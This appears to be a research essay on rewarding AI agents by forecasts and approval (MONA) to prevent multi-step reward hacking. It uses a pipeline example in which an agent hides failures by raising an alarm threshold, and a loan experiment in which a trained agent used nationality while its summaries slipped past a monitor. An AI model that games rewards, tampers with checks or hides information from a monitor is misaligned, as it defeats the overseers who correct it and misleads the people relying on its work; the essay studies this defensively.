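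Training only on HotPotQA raised accuracy from 65% to 73% on HotPotQA and from 65% to 76% on GSM8K, a set of grade-school maths problems. In a larger check with 900 to 1,500 questions per benchmark, SWiRL improved accuracy on all five benchmarks by 6.5 to 8 percentage points, with margins of error of two to three points. The trained Gemma also did better than Gemini, its judge, on two of the five. So an agent can become at least slightly better than its overseer at the task itself when the overseer only has to evaluate single actions.

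Goldie and colleagues also varied which attempts they trained on. Keeping only attempts in which a model judged every step reasonable worked best. Keeping only attempts with a correct final answer was usually worse than keeping everything. The researchers suspect that SWiRL benefits from both good and bad examples.

These results are limited evidence for reward by forecast, for two reasons. The researchers compared SWiRL with the untrained model and with training on example solutions, but not with ordinary reinforcement learning on final answers. And for the filtering, they asked the judge whether a step was reasonable, not what it would lead to. The two questions probably have similar answers in a task of at most ten steps, but the answers can differ in a pipeline, where a reasonable-looking change may cause trouble three weeks later.

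Other systems also show the judge what follows the action. In OpenClaw-RL, this can be an error message, a test result or the user's reply. The judge runs on its own server, so it can be a stronger model and vote several times without making users wait. In simulations, agents adapted to individual users' preferences within about 10.3 sessions. If the judge sees only the immediate reply, its feedback still fits within one step, but training now rewards the agent for eliciting replies that look good. For example, if an agent tells an engineer that a fault is gone, the engineer may reply "thanks", and the judge may count that as success even if the fault remains.

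For agents that work in terminals and code repositories, Wang and colleagues add the average vote to a reward for the final outcome. The outcome reward then reinforces earlier steps again, including any that made the outcome look better than it was. *From Reasoning to Agentic* covers related systems. TARL, which has a language model judge each turn of a tool-using agent, beat strong baselines on τ-bench, a benchmark of customer-service tasks. Another system uses automatic checks for some rewards and a judge for others, and does significantly better than with either source alone. These results are good evidence that judging turns helps agents finish tasks, but weak evidence about reward hacking, because the measure of success was the task's own score.

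*AgentPRM* (2025) argues that an agent's actions, unlike steps in a proof, are rarely correct or incorrect, so a model should score them by how close they bring the agent to its goal and how much progress they make. Closeness to the goal resembles the value of a situation, and progress resembles an advantage, so these scores come nearer to what MONA's approval is supposed to measure.

### Six sources of approval

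A judge that answers the right question can still form its answer in different ways. Farquhar and colleagues describe six ways to construct approval, ordered roughly from safest to least safe. The order mostly follows how much the approval depends on the outcome the agent achieves.

In the safest method, the overseer imagines finishing the task herself. If she is an engineer and the agent proposes to write a test, she considers how she would continue from there and whether the test would help her. She needs to know only the situation, the proposed action and her own abilities. Raising the alarm's threshold would not help her repair anything, so she gives it a low rating. The remaining hacks are single steps that fool her, such as a patch that invents records but appears to recover them. The drawback is that she also gives a low rating to a good first move if she couldn't carry out the rest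 of the plan.

The overseer can relax this by predicting how useful the action will be if the agent continues, without watching what the agent does next. Evaluating a plan is easier than inventing and executing it, so she can approve of a rewrite that she understands but could not have produced. Farquhar and colleagues expect this to be the right choice in many cases. Her prediction now also depends on what she expects the agent to do, which can lead her to reward exploitation. If she predicts whether the month will be quiet, and thinks that the agent will exploit a weaker alarm, she has to give a high rating to raising the alarm's threshold. She avoids this by predicting whether the records will arrive instead.

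The overseer could also delegate the prediction to someone better at it, such as a research team or a prediction market, in which people bet on what will happen and the price serves as the forecast. Training can take place offline, so a forecast can take much longer than would be practical in live use. Her approval then reflects what the forecasters know, including things she doesn't. If the market pays out according to the alarm, traders who notice the raised threshold will bet on a quiet month. The price will rise, and the overseer will reward the first half of the hack without understanding why the forecast is so favorable.

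The overseer can also finish the task herself, in a realistic simulator or in the real pipeline, rather than imagine how she would finish it, and base the approval on the measured reward. Suppose that 70% of her repairs hold, and that raising the alarm threshold would hide two thirds of the failures. Her chance of a month without an alarm is then 0.70 if the agent leaves the threshold alone and 0.90 if the agent raises it. The agent therefore learns to raise the threshold, even though the overseer repairs the pipeline honestly in both cases. This method still rules out hacks that she is very unlikely to complete, such as one that requires her to type a particular odd command. But it also gives the agent a reason to influence her, perhaps with a code comment suggesting that a quick patch is enough.

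If the agent itself finishes the task in the simulator, it can raise the alarm threshold and then deliberately write a sloppy patch. With a perfect simulator, the incentives are the same as in ordinary training, so the only protection comes from the simulator's gaps. For example, if the simulated alarm has a fixed threshold, the agent can't learn to raise it there, and if the simulation contains no engineers, the agent can't learn to mislead them.

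In the most extreme option, the overseer lets the agent finish the real task, waits for the result and computes the approval from it, as ordinary training would. This rewards every multi-step hack that ordinary training rewards, so MONA no longer has any benefit.

### The Loan Application experiment

Farquhar and colleagues tested approval obtained by continuing the task after the action. In their Loan Application experiment, a language model decides on fictional requests for a $5,000 loan without taking nationality into account. It first reads an application and summarizes the relevant facts. It then sees only its own summary and accepts or rejects the application.

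The researchers generated the applications so that nationality would be useful. They drew each applicant's age, income, gender, education and occupation at random, and set expenses to income plus or minus a random amount, typically about 10% of income. They marked an applicant "accept" if income exceeded expenses and "reject" otherwise, then reversed the mark for a random 30% of applicants. Finally, they made every applicant marked "accept" Welsh and every applicant marked "reject" English. Income and expenses therefore predict the mark 70% of the time, while nationality predicts it every time.

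The agent earns 1 for a decision that matches the mark and −1 for one that doesn't. The best it can do on average without nationality is

0.70 × 1 + 0.30 × (−1) = 0.40

and with nationality it can reach 1. A higher average than 0.40 is therefore a warning sign. A second model, which training didn't change, reads each summary and subtracts up to 1 from the reward for the summary, depending on how clearly it refers to nationality.

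Both the agent and the monitor were Gemini 1.5 Flash, as in the test-writing experiment, and the researchers trained with five random seeds. Ordinary training and MONA again used the same rewards, but under MONA the reward for the decision did not reinforce the summary. The monitor soon gave both agents almost no penalties, less than 0.002 on average. The MONA agent earned a reward of roughly 0.40 for its decisions, and the agent from ordinary training earned more.

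To find out why, the researchers changed the nationality in each application and kept everything else, including the mark. The ordinarily trained agent's reward fell sharply, while the MONA agent's hardly changed. The forbidden information had therefore influenced the ordinarily trained agent's decisions, even though the monitor found almost nothing to penalise.

Next, the researchers kept one-step training but replaced the monitor's judgement with a rollout. A frozen model, which training leaves unchanged, read the summary and made the loan decision. The reward for that decision served as the approval for the summary. This is the construction in which the overseer finishes the task, except that the frozen model takes the overseer's place. The agent quickly learned to exploit this setup, and nationality again affected the decisions.

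One-step training couldn't prevent this, because the outcome was now part of the summary's reward. The agent no longer had any reason to coordinate with its later self, but it could increase its reward by influencing the frozen model. To test how easy this was, the researchers gave a frozen model summaries from ordinary training and compared its decisions with the agent's own. Early in training, the frozen model got almost as much reward as the agent, so the first hack the agent learned needed little cooperation from its second step. The agent later found a better hack that depended on making the decision itself.

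The experiment is strong evidence against using rollouts as approval where the measured reward is wrong, but weaker evidence that forecasts are a good replacement. Farquhar and colleagues class the monitor as an overseer that predicts how useful an action will be, but it only checked for references to nationality and did not assess whether a summary would help with the decision. In one run, they accidentally rewarded references to nationality instead of penalising them, and the results were much the same. They think this is because the model tends not to mention nationality anyway. MONA's good result here therefore came largely from cutting off the later reward and had little to do with the content of the approval.

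### Labels from rollouts, judges and people

Process reward models score the individual steps of a solution. Their developers have compared similar ways to produce these scores for several years, mostly in mathematics, where the final answer is easy to check and an agent has little opportunity to tamper with the check.

*Math-Shepherd* (Peiyi Wang and colleagues, 2024) popularised using rollouts to label the steps of a solution. A language model completes a partly finished solution several times. The label for the latest step is either the share of completions that reach the right answer or, more simply, "good" if at least one does. Earlier projects had paid people to label steps, so this made labels much cheaper. The share of correct completions also directly estimates the action value, with the completing model as the stated policy.

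The estimate is noisy if there are few rollouts. In the pipeline example, the true values are 0.50 for patching and 0.70 for writing the test. With eight rollouts of each action, the estimated difference has a standard error of about 0.24, which is larger than the true difference of 0.20. Reducing the standard error to 0.05 would take more than 180 rollouts per action. That is feasible for a maths problem, but each pipeline rollout takes a month unless the company has a simulator.

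Zhenru Zhang and colleagues (2025) found in *The Lessons of Developing Process Reward Models in Mathematical Reasoning* that labels from rollouts typically led to worse reward models than labels from a model judge or from people. Rollouts can mislabel a step because a model sometimes reaches the right answer from a wrong step, or a wrong answer from a correct one. To address this, they kept only the examples on which the rollouts and a model judge agreed.

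If the agent reliably notices and repairs a certain mistake, the mistake does little harm, so such a label accurately predicts the step's effects even though it is wrong about whether the step is correct. The finding therefore doesn't show that judges forecast better than rollouts. But an overseer who worries about hacks has another reason to care about the step itself, because a successful hack also looks like a bad step followed by a good result.

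In *Rewarding Progress*, Amrith Setlur and colleagues (2024) asked which policy should complete the solution after a step. They reward each step by its advantage, which is how much it changes the probability of eventually reaching the right answer, and estimate this with a separate model called a prover. A prover that is too strong succeeds after good and bad steps alike, and one that is too weak fails after both, so neither helps distinguish the steps. Similarly, an engineer who can rescue any pipeline would do equally well starting with a test or a patch. Compared with rewarding outcomes alone, training with these progress rewards was five to six times as sample-efficient and improved accuracy by more than 6%.

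There is less agreement on how to label the steps of agents that use tools. *HISR* (2026) divides the methods for scoring an agent's turns into those that train on step labels, from tree search or GPT-4, and those that infer each turn's contribution from the final outcome. Accurate labels are expensive, so the labels in use are noisy. Because a sub-goal can take several turns, *HISR* also questions whether a single turn is the right unit and proposes rewarding whole segments. *AgentProcessBench* (2026) has people label how effective each step of a tool-using agent is, and uses the labels to test model judges. Human labels cost the most, but developers can use them to check the cheaper sources.

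Much of the field is moving towards using outcomes to reward single steps. According to *What Does Multi-Turn Reinforcement Learning Really Improve in LLM Agents?* (2026), a common response to sparse final rewards is to derive a signal for each step from the outcome, for example by comparing attempts that pass through the same situation. This makes sense for a developer who trusts the final reward. Farquhar and colleagues rule out several such methods, including *Math-Shepherd*, as sources of approval.

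### An overseer that learns from results

A frozen reward model doesn't observe the consequences of the action that it rates. It can still have learned from the consequences of earlier actions, and Christiano's point that approval can depend on past results applies to it directly. Consider how this could happen in the pipeline:

1. In some early repairs, an agent happens to raise the alarm's threshold while tidying up, and quiet months follow.
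2. The company trains a reward model to predict from the first few steps of a repair whether the month will be quiet.
3. The reward model learns that a raised threshold is a good sign and rates it 0.90.
4. One-step training on these ratings teaches the next agent to raise the threshold.

The outcome of an attempt changes the reward model's weights, which affects the agent one round of training later. Within a single attempt, later rewards do not reinforce earlier actions.

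If the company continuously updates the reward model on the agent's own results, the method differs little from ordinary training. Many ordinary algorithms include a model called a critic, which learns from past returns to predict future ones, and some reinforce each action according to the critic's estimate alone. Because the critic learns from measured returns, it comes to value whatever leads to high returns, including tampering, even though the training has the same form as one-step training with approval. Training each action only on its own reward therefore protects against multi-step hacks only if the approval comes from a source other than returns the agent can corrupt.

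The company could train the reward model on a more trustworthy result, for example by having someone compare the shops' own records with the database for a sample of repairs. It could also train only on repairs made by people, or by agents that training has not yet pushed towards keeping the alarm quiet. Both would reduce the problem but not remove it, since people also learn which repairs work by looking at alarms. *Extending MONA in Camera Dropbox* (Heath, 2026) uses a small grid world to train one model to predict whether an action leads to the intended behaviour and another to predict whether it leads to a hack, and takes the difference as the reward. This requires past attempts in which someone has identified the hacks, which is easy in a grid world but hard in a company's pipeline.

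### When a forecast isn't an effect

Past results can mislead even if every measurement is accurate. The overseer wants to know what an action causes, but a forecast conditioned on the agent taking the action can differ from the action's actual effects, because the agent's choice may itself be evidence about the situation.

Suppose half of all pipeline faults are easy and half are hard. Writing a test first helps with both, but especially with hard ones. The agent can tell them apart, and it writes a test first for nine out of ten hard faults but only one out of ten easy ones. The company runs a prediction market with two contracts, one for repairs that begin with a patch and one for repairs that begin with a test. Each pays 1 if the repair holds and 0 if it doesn't, and the market cancels bets on the action the agent doesn't take. The traders know the agent's habits but can't tell whether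 a fault is easy or hard.

| First action | Repair holds, easy fault | Repair holds, hard fault | Average over all faults | Market price |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Patch | 0.80 | 0.20 | 0.50 | 0.74 |
| Test | 0.90 | 0.50 | 0.70 | 0.54 |

The price of the test contract is 0.1 × 0.90 + 0.9 × 0.50 = 0.54, since nine out of ten repairs that begin with a test involve a hard fault. The price of the patch contract is 0.9 × 0.80 + 0.1 × 0.20 = 0.74. Both prices are accurate forecasts, but if the company uses them as approval, it teaches the agent to patch, which is the worse choice for both easy and hard faults.

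The problem disappears if the traders know as much about the fault as whoever chooses the action. The prices would then be 0.80 and 0.90 for an easy fault, and 0.20 and 0.50 for a hard one. The company can also remove the problem by choosing the first action at random in a small share of repairs and canceling the bets on the rest. A randomly chosen action does not depend on the fault, so the prices move to 0.50 and 0.70. But some repairs then begin with the worse action, and traders have less reason to study the market when most of their bets are canceled.

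A language model that learns from the company's records can make the same mistake, since repairs that begin with a test fail more often in those records. Even without such records, a judge may treat the action as a clue about the agent. For instance, it may reason that only a careful agent would write a test and that careful agents do good repairs, and so overrate a useless test. The prompt should therefore ask how the repair would go if someone had assigned this action to the agent, and how it would go if they had assigned the alternative. The company can use the repairs whose first action it chose at random to check whether a judge really separates the action's effect from what the action suggests about the agent.

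## How well people and language models predict what an action leads to

An overseer who asks the right question about an action can still answer it wrongly, because she may not know how the world will respond or what the agent will do next, and she may misjudge whether the result is good.

The pipeline's missing records could come from one shop's broken till or from a supplier that changes its file format every few weeks. The overseer can't predict how long a repair will last until she knows which is the cause.

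She also needs to know the agent. Writing a test first leads to a lasting repair 70% of the time if the agent does the rest of the job as well as anyone could. Suppose an agent that writes the test and then ignores it succeeds only 40% of the time, because it has spent its effort on something it never uses. An agent that runs its test in one repair out of five then succeeds with probability

0.2 × 0.70 + 0.8 × 0.40 = 0.46

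which is below the 0.50 for patching. An overseer who knows everything about pipelines but assumes a diligent agent would reward the wrong action. She can correct this only by watching how the agent works.

Misjudging the result is harder to notice. Suppose every record arrives for a month, but the repair stamps each sale with the day it was loaded instead of the day it was made. An overseer who only counts records predicts that the repair will succeed and, a month later, concludes that it did. Comparing her predictions with the outcomes won't reveal the error, because she misjudges both in the same way.

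Most of the available measurements test only predictions of how the world responds to an action. A benchmark's designers decide in advance what counts as success, and usually no agent makes later choices that affect the outcome. An overseer who rates a real agent's steps can also misjudge what counts as success or what the agent will do later, so her predictions will probably be less accurate than those measured below.

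### Why ranking is easier than forecasting

A ranking depends only on the difference between the two errors, and much of what the overseer doesn't know, such as whether the supplier will change its format again, pushes both estimates off in the same direction. If s is the typical error of each estimate and ρ the correlation between the two errors, the typical error of the difference is

s × √(2(1 − ρ))

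If s = 0.15, a true value of 0.70 could easily be forecast as 0.55 or 0.85. When the errors in the two forecasts are unrelated, the difference between them is typically off by 0.21, and the overseer wrongly ranks the patch above the test about 17% of the time, assuming her errors follow a bell curve. When the errors have a correlation of 0.9, the difference is typically off by only 0.07, and she gets the order wrong about once in 700 comparisons, even though her forecast of each outcome is no more accurate.

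When approval competes with an immediate reward, though, the overseer has to get the size of the difference between actions roughly right, as well as their order. If patching also earns an immediate reward of 0.15 because the figures look right by noon, it is worth 0.65 in total and the test is worth 0.70, so training should still favour the test. But if the overseer estimates 0.55 for the patch and 0.65 for the test, patching gets a total of 0.70, and training favours it even though she ranked the repairs correctly.

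### People predicting experiments

Economists have tested how well people predict the effect of a deliberate change. *Predicting Experimental Results* (DellaVigna and Pope, 2018) compared forecasts of an experiment with its results. Online workers did a tedious key-pressing task under different rates of pay and several non-monetary incentives. The study had 208 academic experts forecast the results of 15 of these treatments. PhD students, undergraduates, MBA students and an online sample made forecasts too.

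The experts' average forecast came close to the results and beat 96% of the individual forecasts. Experts' citations, academic rank and field didn't correlate with their accuracy. As a group, experts had smaller errors than non-experts, but they were no better at ranking the treatments. On this evidence, an overseer who only has to rank actions has little reason to prefer experts, but good reason to average several people's forecasts. However, this was a favourable case for forecasting, because the effects appeared within minutes in a task that anyone can picture.

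The experts were worse at predicting how much the results would depend on the circumstances. A follow-up, *Stability of Experimental Results* (DellaVigna and Pope, 2022), reran the experiment with changes, such as a different task, and compared results across demographic groups. The results were more stable than the experts expected. Assuming full stability predicted the outcome very well, while the experts' forecasts were not very informative.

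Research projects are closer to the work that agents do. In *The Ideation–Execution Gap*, Si, Hashimoto and Yang (2025) had 43 researchers each carry out one randomly assigned research idea. Human experts wrote 19 of the ideas, and an AI system built on Claude 3.5 Sonnet generated the other 24. The researchers spent an average of 103 hours each. Reviewers who didn't know where the ideas came from then scored the finished projects from 1 to 10. In an earlier study, other reviewers had scored the same ideas before anyone carried them out, including on how effective they expected each to be.

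| Source of the idea | Expected effectiveness | Effectiveness once carried out |
|---|---|---|
| Human experts | 4.83 | 4.78 |
| AI system | 6.00 | 4.13 |

As proposals, the AI's ideas scored 1.17 points higher than the human ones. After they were carried out, they scored 0.66 points lower, although with only 43 projects this second gap could be chance. The reviewers had overrated the AI's ideas by almost two points and the human ideas hardly at all. An overseer with the same bias would steer training towards proposals that only look effective.

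The human ideas kept their average score, even though an idea's scores before and after correlated only weakly on most measures. The reviewers' errors on individual ideas must have largely cancelled out, so the stable average doesn't show that they could tell good ideas from bad.

The reviewers' comments suggest that the correlation was weak partly because they judged ideas and finished projects differently. When they saw only the idea, they often assumed that the method would work and asked how exciting that would be. One wrote that the result was "pretty hard to predict" and then rated the idea on the assumption that the experiments would succeed. With finished projects, they looked at the actual performance and also noticed weak baselines and high computing costs. The correlation may also be weak partly because the scores given after the work are opinions too, and two groups of reviewers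 can disagree about what is good.

### Models that have seen results

Wen, Si and colleagues (2025), in *Predicting Empirical AI Research Outcomes with Language Models*, used measured results instead of opinions. They took pairs of competing ideas from published AI papers, such as two methods for getting a chatbot to break its rules, and asked which had done better on most of the paper's benchmarks. Answering this requires only ranking two actions by their effects.

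Five experts judged each of 45 pairs from language research, spending about nine minutes per pair. Their majority vote was right 48.9% of the time, no better than chance. Counting only the best expert in each topic, chosen after the results were known, raised this to 60%. Wen and colleagues trained a version of OpenAI's GPT-4.1 on 6,000 earlier pairs and gave it a tool for finding related papers. It got 64.4% right (29 of 45). Random guessing would do at least that well about 4% of the time, so the model's lead over the experts is suggestive at best.

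The larger test, on all 1,585 pairs, is more convincing. The trained system was right 77% of the time, against 52% for GPT-4.1 before training. Papers usually report that their own method wins, but the system had apparently not just learned to pick the newer idea, since it was about as accurate on pairs in which the older idea won. On a separate set of 35 unpublished ideas, some written by an AI, accuracy fell to 63.6%, which is probably a better guide to how such a judge would do on an agent's own proposals.

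Models not trained for this task, including o3, OpenAI's reasoning model of the time, scored near chance, partly because an answer counted as wrong if it changed when the two ideas swapped places. Training on results improved accuracy. Wen and colleagues also tried training GPT-4.1 on chains of reasoning that had led it to correct answers, but this didn't help, and its accuracy was 48%.

Newer models do better without special training, but they still benefit greatly from seeing results. In *Language Models as AI Research World Models*, Wang, Liu and colleagues (2026) had Claude Opus 5 predict how much a proposed change, such as a different learning-rate schedule, would improve an AI system. They had records of 2,653 real experiments in nine settings, and they used Spearman correlation to compare the predicted order with the true order, where 1 means the orders match, 0 means they are unrelated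 and −1 means one is the exact reverse of the other.

Across five settings, Opus scored 0.51 on average when given only a description of the setting and the proposed change. With records of earlier experiments from the same setting in its prompt, it scored 0.77 on changes it hadn't seen. Records from other settings helped less, raising the average from 0.63 to 0.73 in a separate test. In one of those settings, they raised the ranking score from 0.72 to 0.78 but increased the average error in the predicted gains by about 8%.

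Seeing records of results also improved predictions more than using a stronger model or reasoning for longer. In one setting, Wang and colleagues compared 13 models, and the weakest model with records did better than the strongest without them. Increasing the reasoning effort from lowest to highest raised the correlation from 0.61 to 0.65, while adding records at the lowest effort raised it to 0.89.

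This complicates approval, because the records that most improve a judge can also corrupt it. The records in these experiments came from fixed benchmarks that the researchers ran themselves. But a company's repair log can also contain the results of tampering, so the gains carry over only to the extent that the company can trust the log.

### Forecasting events and forecasting effects

The best-known results on AI forecasting are about events that the forecast doesn't affect, rather than what an action leads to. The Forecasting Research Institute runs ForecastBench, which compares AI systems with superforecasters, people with exceptional forecasting records. Some of its questions come from prediction markets and others from data series such as share prices.

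The Forecasting Research Institute reports in *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* that several systems were statistically indistinguishable from superforecasters in July 2026. The best system, from the company Cassi AI, combines several models and searches for current information. On market questions, it ranked slightly above the superforecasters' median forecast.

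The comparison has weaknesses. The superforecasters last made predictions in 2024, so the institute has to extrapolate their current performance. Good Judgment's *Not So Fast* objects that databases can settle some of the market questions, such as whether July 2026 would be the warmest July on record. Good Judgment sells human forecasts, so it has an interest in the answer. *The Copier Line* (Dominus, 2026) points out that forecasters see the market's price when they answer. Once Dominus allowed for the number of comparisons, none of the 527 forecasters on ForecastBench by August clearly beat that price, and neither did the superforecasters.

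Direct contests also suggest that bots are catching up with human forecasters. In Metaculus's spring 2026 tournament, a team of leading bots scored −1.25 against ten professional forecasters on 99 questions, with a margin of error of about 3.6 points either way. A score of 0 means equal accuracy, and the bots had scored −20 in the previous comparison, in 2025. Combining forecasts accounted for some of the team's result, since nine of the ten professionals still beat every individual bot. Hindustan Times' *Artificial intelligence now beats some of the best human forecasters* reports that an AI won the seasonal Metaculus Cup for the first time on 5 September 2026, and that other AIs came second and fifth. The questions included the price of Brent crude oil and the spread of a hantavirus outbreak. The human entrants were not necessarily the world's best.

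AI systems can forecast events over a few months about as well as very good human forecasters. But an overseer has to predict how two possible futures differ, when only one of them will happen, and a forecaster who is good at predicting events may not be good at this. Metaculus reminds its own bots in their prompt that good forecasters put extra weight on the status quo. That is good advice for a tournament, but an overseer that always predicts the status quo will give every action the same rating.

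Astral Codex Ten's *The AI Forecasting Agenda* gives some direct evidence of a gap. It reports that around late 2025 the Forecasting Research Institute tested AIs on conditional questions, which ask how likely one event is if another happens, and that the AIs did significantly worse on these than on ordinary questions. The institute's experts expect gradual improvement and are preparing a better test. Even a good answer to a conditional question can reflect a correlation rather than an effect, as happened in the market in repair contracts.

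Games get round this, because a researcher can load a saved game, change one thing and play on from both versions. Li, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *CivWorldBench*, did so with Freeciv, an open-source strategy game in which civilizations found cities, trade, do research and fight. They made eleven kinds of edit, for example to a civilization's treasury or its attitude towards a neighbour. Language models read reports on the game so far and forecast quantities with and without the edit. Li and colleagues then compared the predicted effect with the actual one:

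score = 1 − (sum of |predicted effect − actual effect|) / (sum of |actual effect|)

A perfect forecaster scores 1, and one who predicts that no edit has any effect scores 0. A model that predicts a gain of 25 when the true gain is 10 scores −0.5, although it got the direction right.

In the basic version of the game, ten of the eleven models predicted the direction of effects better than chance. All eleven scored below 0 on predicting the size of effects, and nine scored below −0.3. Claude Opus 5 came closest to 0, with −0.08. Even when a model got the direction right, its predicted effect was more than twice the actual one in 17% to 35% of cases, depending on the model. The models underestimated other effects, so halving every prediction wouldn't fix the problem.

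Li and colleagues also tested placebos, edits chosen to have little or no relevant effect. Most models changed their forecasts about as much for these as for real edits. Apparently, describing a change was enough to make a model predict an effect. A company could test its own judge by adding steps that shouldn't matter, such as renaming a variable, and checking whether they lead the judge to predict that the repair will hold better.

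Knowledge of the particular world helped here, as it had in the research experiments. By itself, GPT-5.6 Sol scored −0.60 on size. With tools and a manual covering the game's rules and patterns from 447 other games, it scored +0.13. The highest achievable score is estimated at only about +0.39, because chance events make the two versions diverge.

Models that were good at ordinary forecasting were not always good at predicting effects. GLM-5.3 was the best unaided model at forecasting quantities in unedited games and second best at predicting the size of effects, but on their direction it scored only about half as far above chance as Opus did. Li and colleagues also had four models advise an agent that was playing the game, and compared the resulting plans with plans the agent had reviewed by itself. Advice from Sol and Opus raised the civilization's score by 1.40 and 1.28 points. Advice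 from Kimi K3 lowered it by 0.66, although Kimi had the best results of the four at ordinary forecasting. Four advisers are too few to establish a pattern, but an overseer shouldn't choose a judge by its rank at ordinary forecasting.

### Judging steps in the middle of a task

Benchmarks for judging intermediate steps mostly test whether a model can tell if a step is correct. In ProcessBench (2024), models must find the first wrong step in worked solutions to maths problems. AgentProcessBench comes closer to testing whether a model can predict where a step leads, because it uses human labels for how effective a tool-using agent's steps are. But these labels are still human judgements, and a model that agrees with them may share the labellers' mistakes.

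Saved games allow a stricter test. Li and colleagues had five models predict the state of the game at several points before the final answer, either by filling in a table or by writing a small program to simulate the game. They then checked those predictions against what happened. In 4.7% to 9.5% of cases, a model beat a simple trend forecast on the final answer without beating it on the states in between. A company that checked only final outcomes would count such a forecast as a success.

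Models that made better intermediate forecasts also tended to predict the effects of edits better. Both formats helped Sol, the strongest of the five, and writing a simulator helped it most. A judge of pipeline repairs could likewise be required to predict intermediate results, for instance that the new test will fail tonight and that the log will then point to one shop. Engineers could check those predictions within hours, well before the month ends.

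### How far ahead prediction works

*ForecastBench-Sim* (Lee, Merrill and Karger, 2026) used the game Freeciv to measure how accuracy changes as forecasts look further ahead. Nine models read a report on a game at turn 60 and gave probabilities for later events. The researchers scored the forecasts with the Brier score, the average squared difference between the probability and the outcome, which counts as 1 if the event happened and 0 if it didn't. Lower is better, and a forecaster who always answers 0.50 scores 0.25.

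The models averaged 0.205 for events 30 turns ahead. They averaged 0.287 at 150 turns and 0.264 at 210 turns, both worse than if they had answered 0.50 every time. For quantities such as the number of cities, the error at 210 turns was 4.8 times the error at 30. The models answered questions about the report almost perfectly, so misreading it can't explain much of the error. The nine models included o3 and GPT-5.1, which are well behind the current best.

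Forecasts of real events show the same tendency. *LLM-as-a-Prophet* (2025) tracked forecasts on prediction-market questions and found that they generally improve as the event approaches, because more information becomes available. Skilled forecasters can predict somewhat further ahead. In a 2015 study by Barbara Mellers and colleagues, described in the Hindustan Times article, superforecasters were as good at telling which events would happen 300 days ahead as ordinary forecasters were at 60 days.

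A month-long pipeline repair is well within the range of these tests, and the Metaculus Cup covers four months. There is little evidence on predictions over years, since few researchers want to wait that long for results. The curve may also have a different shape for predictions of effects. Events that disturb both futures equally cancel out when the two are compared, however far off those events are, but the effect of a single step can disappear among everything else that happens in the meantime.

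### Calibration

A forecaster is calibrated if events happen as often as its forecasts imply. For example, about 70% of the events it gives a probability of 0.7 should occur (*Two Heads Are Better Than One*, 2026). Calibration is a common test of forecasters, but a calibrated overseer can still be useless for training.

Consider 200 repairs, of which 100 begin with a test and 100 with a patch. As the true values imply, 70 of the first group hold and 50 of the second. Three overseers make predictions:

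| Overseer | Prediction for test | Prediction for patch | Calibrated | Brier score | Preferred action |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Knows only the overall rate | 0.60 | 0.60 | Yes | 0.24 | None |
| Too optimistic | 0.90 | 0.70 | No | 0.27 | Test |
| Exactly right | 0.70 | 0.50 | Yes | 0.23 | Test |

The overseer who knows only that 60% of repairs hold is perfectly calibrated but can't teach the agent anything, because every repair gets the same forecast. The optimist would train the agent correctly despite having the worst Brier score. Even knowing each repair's exact chance of holding improves the score by only 0.01 over forecasting the overall rate. *Can LLMs Predict the Future?* (2026) recommends comparing a model's Brier score with that of a constant forecast, because a low score may reflect only the overall rate. For approval, the company should also check how often the judge ranks the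 better of two actions higher.

Calibration matters when approval competes with an immediate reward, and when a step carries a small chance of serious damage. A judge that estimates a 1% chance of damage when the true chance is 10% will approve steps that eventually delete the accountants' database. Language models can be badly wrong when estimating very low or very high probabilities. In an analysis that Lee and colleagues cite, a model gave a treasury value that it estimated a civilization had only a 10% chance of falling below. In forecasts 180 to 210 turns ahead, the civilization ended up below that value about half the time.

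### Checking the judge without rewarding the outcome

The company can test how well its judge predicts by choosing the first action at random in a sample of repairs and waiting for the results. The judge's prediction must be recorded before anyone carries out the action, and the results should come from the shops' own records, since an agent may have changed the alarm.

With 100 repairs that begin with a test and 100 that begin with a patch, the measured difference in success has a standard error of about 0.07. Samples of this size are large enough to detect a true difference of 0.20 but not one of 0.05. The repairs can run side by side, so the check takes little more than a month. The sample should include many actions that the judge rated highly, because training will make those actions common.

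Testing the judge's predictions on old repairs would give results at once, but the judge may already know how those repairs turned out. *AI forecasting in 2026* raises this problem for claims that AI systems match superforecasters. Some of the tests behind those claims used questions whose answers were already known, and a system that searches the web can find an article written after the event.

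The company must not use any of these results to reward the agent. It keeps the sampled repairs out of the agent's training data and leaves the judge unchanged while it collects them. If the judge is too optimistic, the company can correct its ratings with a single curve that, for example, turns every 0.90 into 0.70 and every 0.70 into 0.50. As long as the curve always rises, it can change the size of the difference between two actions' ratings but not which rating is higher. A misleading outcome therefore can't cause the correction to move raising the threshold above leaving the alarm alone. A separate correction for each kind of action would be more accurate, but it would make the higher rating depend on the measured results.

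Replacing a judge that fails the check also lets some information about outcomes influence the choice of judge. If the company tries twenty judges and keeps the one whose highest-rated actions led to the best months, it selects for whatever produced those months. If it measures those months by the alarm, it could well end up with a judge that approves of raising the threshold. The danger is smaller if it uses the shops' own records, and smaller still if it tries only a few judges and tests the winner on repairs that weren't used to choose it.

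## Explanations from the agent and how the overseer checks them

An overseer who has every file the agent has read can still know less about a proposed action than the agent does, because she doesn't see the work that went into choosing it, such as comparing log entries or ruling out alternatives. The forecasters in the previous section mostly worked without help from whoever chose the action. An overseer who hears the agent's reasons might predict the action's effects better, as long as she can tell which reasons are true.

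### How much the overseer has to know

Christiano calls this the informed oversight problem. In *Abstract approval-direction* he claims that an overseer needs to know everything an AI system knows, "and nothing more", to guide the system's choices. His example is an AI choosing between two boxes, one of which contains a diamond.

Suppose an AI must pick the right one of two boxes, and its evidence makes box A 80% likely to be right. An overseer without that evidence rates each box 0.50, so the AI learns nothing from her ratings. If she has the same evidence, she rates A 0.80 and B 0.20, and the AI learns to pick A. If she has also looked inside the boxes, she rates the right one 1 and the other 0. The AI hasn't looked, so it still expects A to earn 0.80 and learns to make the same choice. Her extra knowledge is therefore harmless but unnecessary for the AI to learn to choose well.

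An overseer can be smarter than the agent and still not know enough to evaluate its action. In one of Christiano's examples, somebody asks an agent for an original picture, and the agent copies an existing one with a few changes. The agent had to look at only one picture to do this, but an overseer who wants to rule out copying has to consider every existing picture.

jessicat's *Informed oversight* (2016) gives a similar example with a Sudoku that has many solutions. The agent solves it and hands in only some of the numbers. The overseer can solve the puzzle too, but her solutions probably differ from the agent's, so she can't tell whether its numbers belong to any complete solution. If the agent showed her the rest of its solution, she could check it in a minute.

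Christiano's *Concrete approval-directed agents* lists what must be true for an overseer to be able to judge actions by their explanations. The agent must be nearly as good at explaining its actions as at choosing them. The overseer, with help from AI assistants, must be able to evaluate explanations as if she were as smart as those assistants. And the agent must not be able to learn actions that are useless but immune to criticism.

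### From an explanation to a reward

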